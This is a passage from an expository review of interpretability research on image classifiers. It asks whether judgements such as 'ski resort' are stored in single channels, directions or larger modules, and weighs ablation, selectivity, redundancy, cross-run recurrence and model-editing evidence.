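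*Contravariance Theory* (2026) formalizes and proves a related idea. Suppose two networks solve a sufficiently hard task and are sufficiently minimal, meaning roughly that they have no spare capacity. If their adjacent layers match up to a linear transformation, their individual channels must match too. The theorem doesn't settle whether this holds for ordinary image classifiers, which often have considerable spare capacity.

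On the second view, the right unit is a direction, or a subspace spanned by a few directions. The next layer takes weighted sums of channels, so it can read a feature along the direction (0.8, 0.6) across two channels as easily as one in a single channel. A layer can also have more feature directions than channels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) adds evidence from other kinds of network, such as language models in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

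*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises two problems for treating a direction as a complete unit. If there are more features than channels, some directions must overlap, and the network has to rely on non-linear steps to limit the interference. Those steps also make the effect of a direction depend on what else is in the picture. For example, suppose a later channel computes ReLU(s + m − 1), where s is the amount of snow and m the amount of mountain. Removing the snow direction lowers the output from 1 to 0 when s = 1 and m = 1, but changes nothing when s = 1 and m = 0.

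The third view is that the judgement belongs to the whole computation, and the edited location is only a convenient place to intervene. Credit for a result can't always be divided among the parts that produce it. In 3 × 4 = 12, setting either factor to zero removes the whole 12, so each factor seems responsible for all of it. Many steps in a deep network depend on each other in this way. The ski-resort channels get their input from 12 earlier layers, and three later layers turn their output into a score. The most direct evidence for this view is that editors can often change the same judgement at several places.

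The views lead to different predictions. If channels are special, random combinations of channels should be less specific to a judgement than single channels are. If directions are the right unit, well-chosen directions should do better than channels, and should match between networks whose channels don't. If the third view is right, equally careful edits in other places should often succeed too.

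### The dispute over selective channels

The argument about single channels began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. From images the network had not trained on, they selected those that most strongly activated a single unit, then those that most strongly activated a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of units. In a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the images selected for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

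They judged the images by eye and did not switch anything off. A few top images may also look alike because similar pictures produce similar activations, and so score similarly along every direction. When Bau and colleagues later counted matches with named concepts in AlexNet, random rotation removed 80% of the distinct concepts. This is better evidence about how easily people can interpret channels, but it doesn't show whether the network needs them.

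Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They scored each channel's class selectivity, SI, with the formula given earlier for channels that respond to a single image, (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest). Here μ_max is the channel's average activation on its strongest class and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. They then set each channel to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose.

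In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and the rise in loss. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The result was similar in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, while a small non-convolutional network for digits had a correlation of only 0.095. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units might be misleading.

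Their measure of harm covered all classes at once, and Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that this hides damage to single classes. For example, "waterfall" lost 50 points of accuracy when its channel was removed, but that loss accounts for only 50/365 = 0.14 points of overall accuracy. A channel whose removal lowered every class's accuracy by one point would look about seven times as important.

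Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the largest drop in accuracy on any single class when each channel was removed. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing any one channel reduced overall accuracy by less than 1%, but for more than half of the channels, removal reduced accuracy on some class by more than 10%. They reproduced the earlier result that removing more selective channels does less harm to overall accuracy, but found that it does more harm to the worst-hit class.

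Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest of the 365 drops in class accuracy will usually be above zero even for a channel with no special role. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared channels with random directions. They rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, removing a channel damaged its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was much smaller. This suggests that channels are more specific than random directions, but a well-chosen direction could be more specific still.

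Both experiments removed channels from finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked instead whether a network has to learn selective channels at all. They trained networks to minimise

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

where the bar denotes the average selectivity over the channels of each layer and then over layers, leaving out the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

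| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |

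Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α tested. At the largest, the ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

A network could in principle avoid the penalty by representing each class with a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels, instead of a single channel. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the training did more than rotate the same features. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before. A class may therefore still have its own direction near the output even when no channel is selective for it.

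These results are compatible because they answer different questions. Leavitt and Morcos found that networks can classify well without strongly selective channels. But ordinary training produces some, and Zhou and colleagues found that removing them from a trained network harms particular classes. Someone editing a network usually starts with a trained one, so the second finding is more relevant to them.

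Class selectivity also differs from selectivity for a feature such as snow, and Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the latter. Suppose a channel responds only to sky and averages 10 on five of ten classes and 0 on the rest. Its average outside its strongest class is 40/9 = 4.4, so its class selectivity is only 0.38, even though it detects one thing. Zhou and colleagues scored how well each channel matched named concepts. Removing a channel with a better match tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, but the link was weaker than for class selectivity. They take this as a sign that such channels contribute to many classes. Bau and colleagues later reached a similar result, so class selectivity may overlook the very channels an editor can name.

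### Redundancy, overlap and compensation

Redundant channels fail the uniqueness test. If either of two snow channels is sufficient for "ski resort", neither is unique. An editor can treat the copies as one part and remove them together, but that part grows with every copy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) suggests how extensive redundancy can be. Its researchers removed about 80% of the filters in a network's most important layers and could still recover its performance to within 4 percentage points.

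Networks may store general rules more redundantly than memorised answers. When Morcos and colleagues removed random channels, networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy on their training images faster than networks trained on true labels. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the same correctly labelled images. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of channels better than the five that did worst. These results agree with the finding that flipping a memorised label takes fewer channels than flipping a correct answer. The judgements people most want to locate may therefore be among the hardest to pin to a few channels.

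The amount of redundancy depends partly on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of its channels in each training step. Removing any one of these channels then did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer channels in the layer had clear labels. Dropout also lowered accuracy by 2%. Channels in the layer before became more important to single classes, as if some of the specialised work had moved there. Two networks with the same design can therefore differ in how cleanly the same judgement can be located.

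When features overlap, removing one also removes part of the others, so the removal fails the specificity test. Overlap is a matter of degree, though, and an editor can often find a part whose removal does little harm on average. It is harder to identify the rare images on which the removal does more harm.

Compensation by later layers defeats the removal test. Let two channels A and B both be 1 when there is snow, and let a later layer compute

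$$S = A + \mathrm{ReLU}(B - A)$$

With both channels intact, S = 1 + 0 = 1, and A supplies all of it. B is a backup that becomes active only when A is missing. If an editor removes A, the second term rises from 0 to 1 and S is still 1, so the removal test wrongly gives A no importance.

### Modules larger than a channel

If single channels are too small a unit, a larger group might be a cleaner location. A module is a group of units that does one job and little else. The usual evidence for two modules is a pair of ablations in which, for example, removing one group harms face recognition but not object recognition, and removing the other does the reverse. Either result alone could mean that the harmed task is easier to disrupt, but the other result rules that out.

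*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2022 work by Dobs and colleagues in which convolutional networks trained on both faces and objects developed a separate group of units for each, without being designed to. However, these are broad tasks, and a group that handles all faces is much less specific than a location for one judgement about them.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for modules among combinations of units, because single units in many networks respond to a mixture of things. It accepts a candidate only after ablation, and scores both the selective harm to one function and the collateral damage to others. These scores correspond to the removal and specificity tests but don't cover uniqueness.

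Training can also encourage modules. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons compete for each input. One training objective sends every image to only a few groups, and another sends different images to different groups. Some groups came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles, and accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network. Simply forcing the network's structure into clusters lowered accuracy and gave the clusters no meaningful roles. As with example-tied dropout for memorised labels, these results provide little evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

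### Whether the same parts recur

A location that exists in only one training run describes only that network, not how networks of its kind recognise something. Channel numbers can't be compared across runs because training can put the snow detector in any position, so researchers have to match channels by what they respond to. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a strict rule, pairing two neurons from different models only if each is the other's nearest match. A looser rule takes the best match for each neuron, so several neurons in one network can share a partner in the other.

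*Complete or Sparse* (2026) applied the looser rule to four networks trained on images (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers). For each neuron, the researchers found the highest correlation with any neuron in another network and compared it with a score for how interpretable the neuron was. The relationship was positive for all twelve ordered pairs of networks, so channels that respond to one recognisable thing are more likely than others to have a counterpart. This supports the first view for some channels but doesn't show how many, and in language models the share can be small. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a comparison of five separately trained copies of GPT-2, in which only 1–5% of neurons counted as universal.

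Separately trained networks might share directions even when their individual channels don't match. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained small toy models that differed only in their random starting point. The models learned many of the same features but arranged them differently over their neurons, and almost no neuron correlated at 0.5 or more with a neuron in another model. When the researchers instead compared the features found by sparse autoencoders, the models with 16 and 32 neurons matched much better. The models with eight neurons matched less well, possibly because they had learned fewer features in common.

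The difficulty is that the autoencoder also starts from random numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders with different starting points can produce different features, and that larger ones seem to diverge more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives figures from outside vision:

| Features in the autoencoder | Features with a match after retraining it |
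|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

The largest autoencoder also used twice as many features at a time as the others, so size may not explain the whole decline. Still, an editor who finds a direction this way should retrain the autoencoder on the same network before treating the direction as a property of the network.

The largest comparison of vision models avoids both channels and autoencoders. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models, 99 of them convolutional, on 22,248 pictures of objects. For each model they did the following:

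1. Take the activations just before the output and calculate how similar the model makes every pair of pictures.
2. Approximate this table of similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a weight of zero or more.
3. Pair the dimensions one to one with those of each other model, and average the squared cosine between partners.
4. Correct the result so that chance agreement scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

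The scores ran from 0.0003 to 0.54. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the same model with a new random start, the median score was 0.84 rather than 1, so the best dimensions reached about 64% of what was possible. People looked at the pictures with the highest weights on each dimension and said what the pictures had in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the lowest-scoring dimensions, compared with 4% of the highest-scoring ones. The dimensions that recurred most were mainly about kinds of object, such as animals or food.

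Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between a dimension's recurrence across models and its contribution to its own model's similarities. This limits how much the recurring dimensions help in finding locations, because a large part of how each model arranges pictures is specific to that model and mostly hard to describe. The researchers did not remove any dimensions, so it is unknown how much these model-specific parts affect the class scores.

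### From a successful edit to a storage claim

An edit to a layer can change a judgement that the layer didn't store. An optimised edit needs only two conditions to work. The activations entering the layer must distinguish the target images from others, and the network's output must respond to what the layer returns. In a network without skip connections, every layer the image passes through meets the second condition. Many layers also meet the first, since a classifier can't tell images apart at the end if an earlier layer has made them identical. An edit can then write a new response into any of these layers, including one that had nothing to do with the original judgement.

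A successful edit is strong evidence that a layer stores the judgement only if edits rarely succeed in layers that don't store it. Suppose edits work 98% of the time in layers that store the judgement and 96% of the time in layers that don't. A success then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the judgement by only 98/96, or 1.02. If the second rate were 10%, a success would multiply the odds by 9.8. Papers often report the success rate only for the chosen layer, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

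In language models, the first case seems closer to the truth. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that rank-one edits worked almost everywhere they were tried, and Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone provide little or no evidence of location. The first paper explains its result by saying, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." It acknowledges that this is hard to square with the fact that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters. According to the same paper, editing experiments on their own do not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the localised component has to be edited to get the change, or whether it is the best one to edit.

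Switching off part of a network is better evidence than an optimised edit, because zeroing 20 channels gives a researcher far less freedom to write in a new answer. If the judgement disappears and the others remain, the network depended on those channels for that judgement. But a judgement can depend on channels that don't store it. A judgement about ski resorts, for example, depends on the early channels that detect edges.

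One reply is that an editor doesn't need to know where a judgement is stored. Someone who wants CLIP to stop calling teapots iPods needs an edit that works on new photographs and doesn't change how CLIP labels real iPods, and can test both directly. If three edits pass, the editor can use the one that takes the least work. Knowing which one changed the "real" location would not improve the result.

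This is a good reply when the tests cover the situations in which people will use the network, but it is weaker when they can't. If a second route to the same error stays inactive in every test image, the editor could find it only by understanding the mechanism. That understanding also matters if someone has to show that information is gone or plans to train the network further, because a suppressed judgement can return. Control also doesn't explain the original network, since an editor can correctly report that changing layer 12 fixes the error without knowing why the network made it.

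### Four candidates against the tests

The table applies the six tests to the channels that Bau and colleagues found for ski resorts, the filter sets that Shah and colleagues removed with COAR, the buzzsaw direction that Hilton and colleagues projected out of a game-playing network, and the rank-one edits that Santurkar and colleagues made for snow and the word "iPod". "Not tested" means the main experiments did not include the test.

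| Test | Ski-resort channels | COAR filter sets | Buzzsaw direction | Rank-one edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 of 512 in one layer | About 1% of filters or fewer | One direction in a layer of 32 channels | One direction in one layer |
| Removal | Accuracy fell almost to guessing | Partial: a fifth of fences still recognised | Partial: at most about half of the expected failures | Not tested: the edit rewrites a response |
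| Sufficiency | Nearly passed within the layer | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Specificity | Small average loss, but other classes share the channels | Varied: none lost overall for fences, 5% for hair colour | Passed for the two other obstacles measured | Small losses on snowy images and real iPods |
| Uniqueness | No rival likely in the layer; other layers not tested | Failed for Waterbirds, where retraining the last layer also works | Doubtful: other ways of detecting buzzsaws remained | Not settled: deeper layers did better in a comparison |
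| Recurrence on other images | Passed | Passed for fences, including sketches | Passed on 10,000 levels | Passed for other classes and objects |
| Recurrence in other training runs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The 20 ski-resort channels come closest to a clean location, but only within one layer of one network. With the other 492 channels off, the network could still distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, but it lost nearly all its ability to identify those other scenes. The 20 channels are therefore enough to decide whether a scene is a ski resort, but not to pick "ski resort" from 365 categories in a working classifier.

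Shah and colleagues selected the filters in the COAR sets because removing them would change the margin, and did not intend the sets to be sufficient. A filter can meet that criterion either by blocking a correct answer or by supporting a wrong one. For an unwanted judgement such as reliance on the blue square, testing for sufficiency would mean keeping the 25 filters, removing others from the same layers and checking whether the square still changed the answer.

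The empty last row is the easiest to fill. Zhou and colleagues came close when they trained five AlexNets from different random starting points. Using three of the networks, they learned to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a channel, based on measures such as how well the channel matches named concepts. The predictions were right for about 39% of channels in the other two networks, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. The link between what a channel detects and which class depends on it therefore carries over from one training run to another. A test of recurrence would also repeat the whole search for ski-resort channels in each network and check whether it again finds about 20, including channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.
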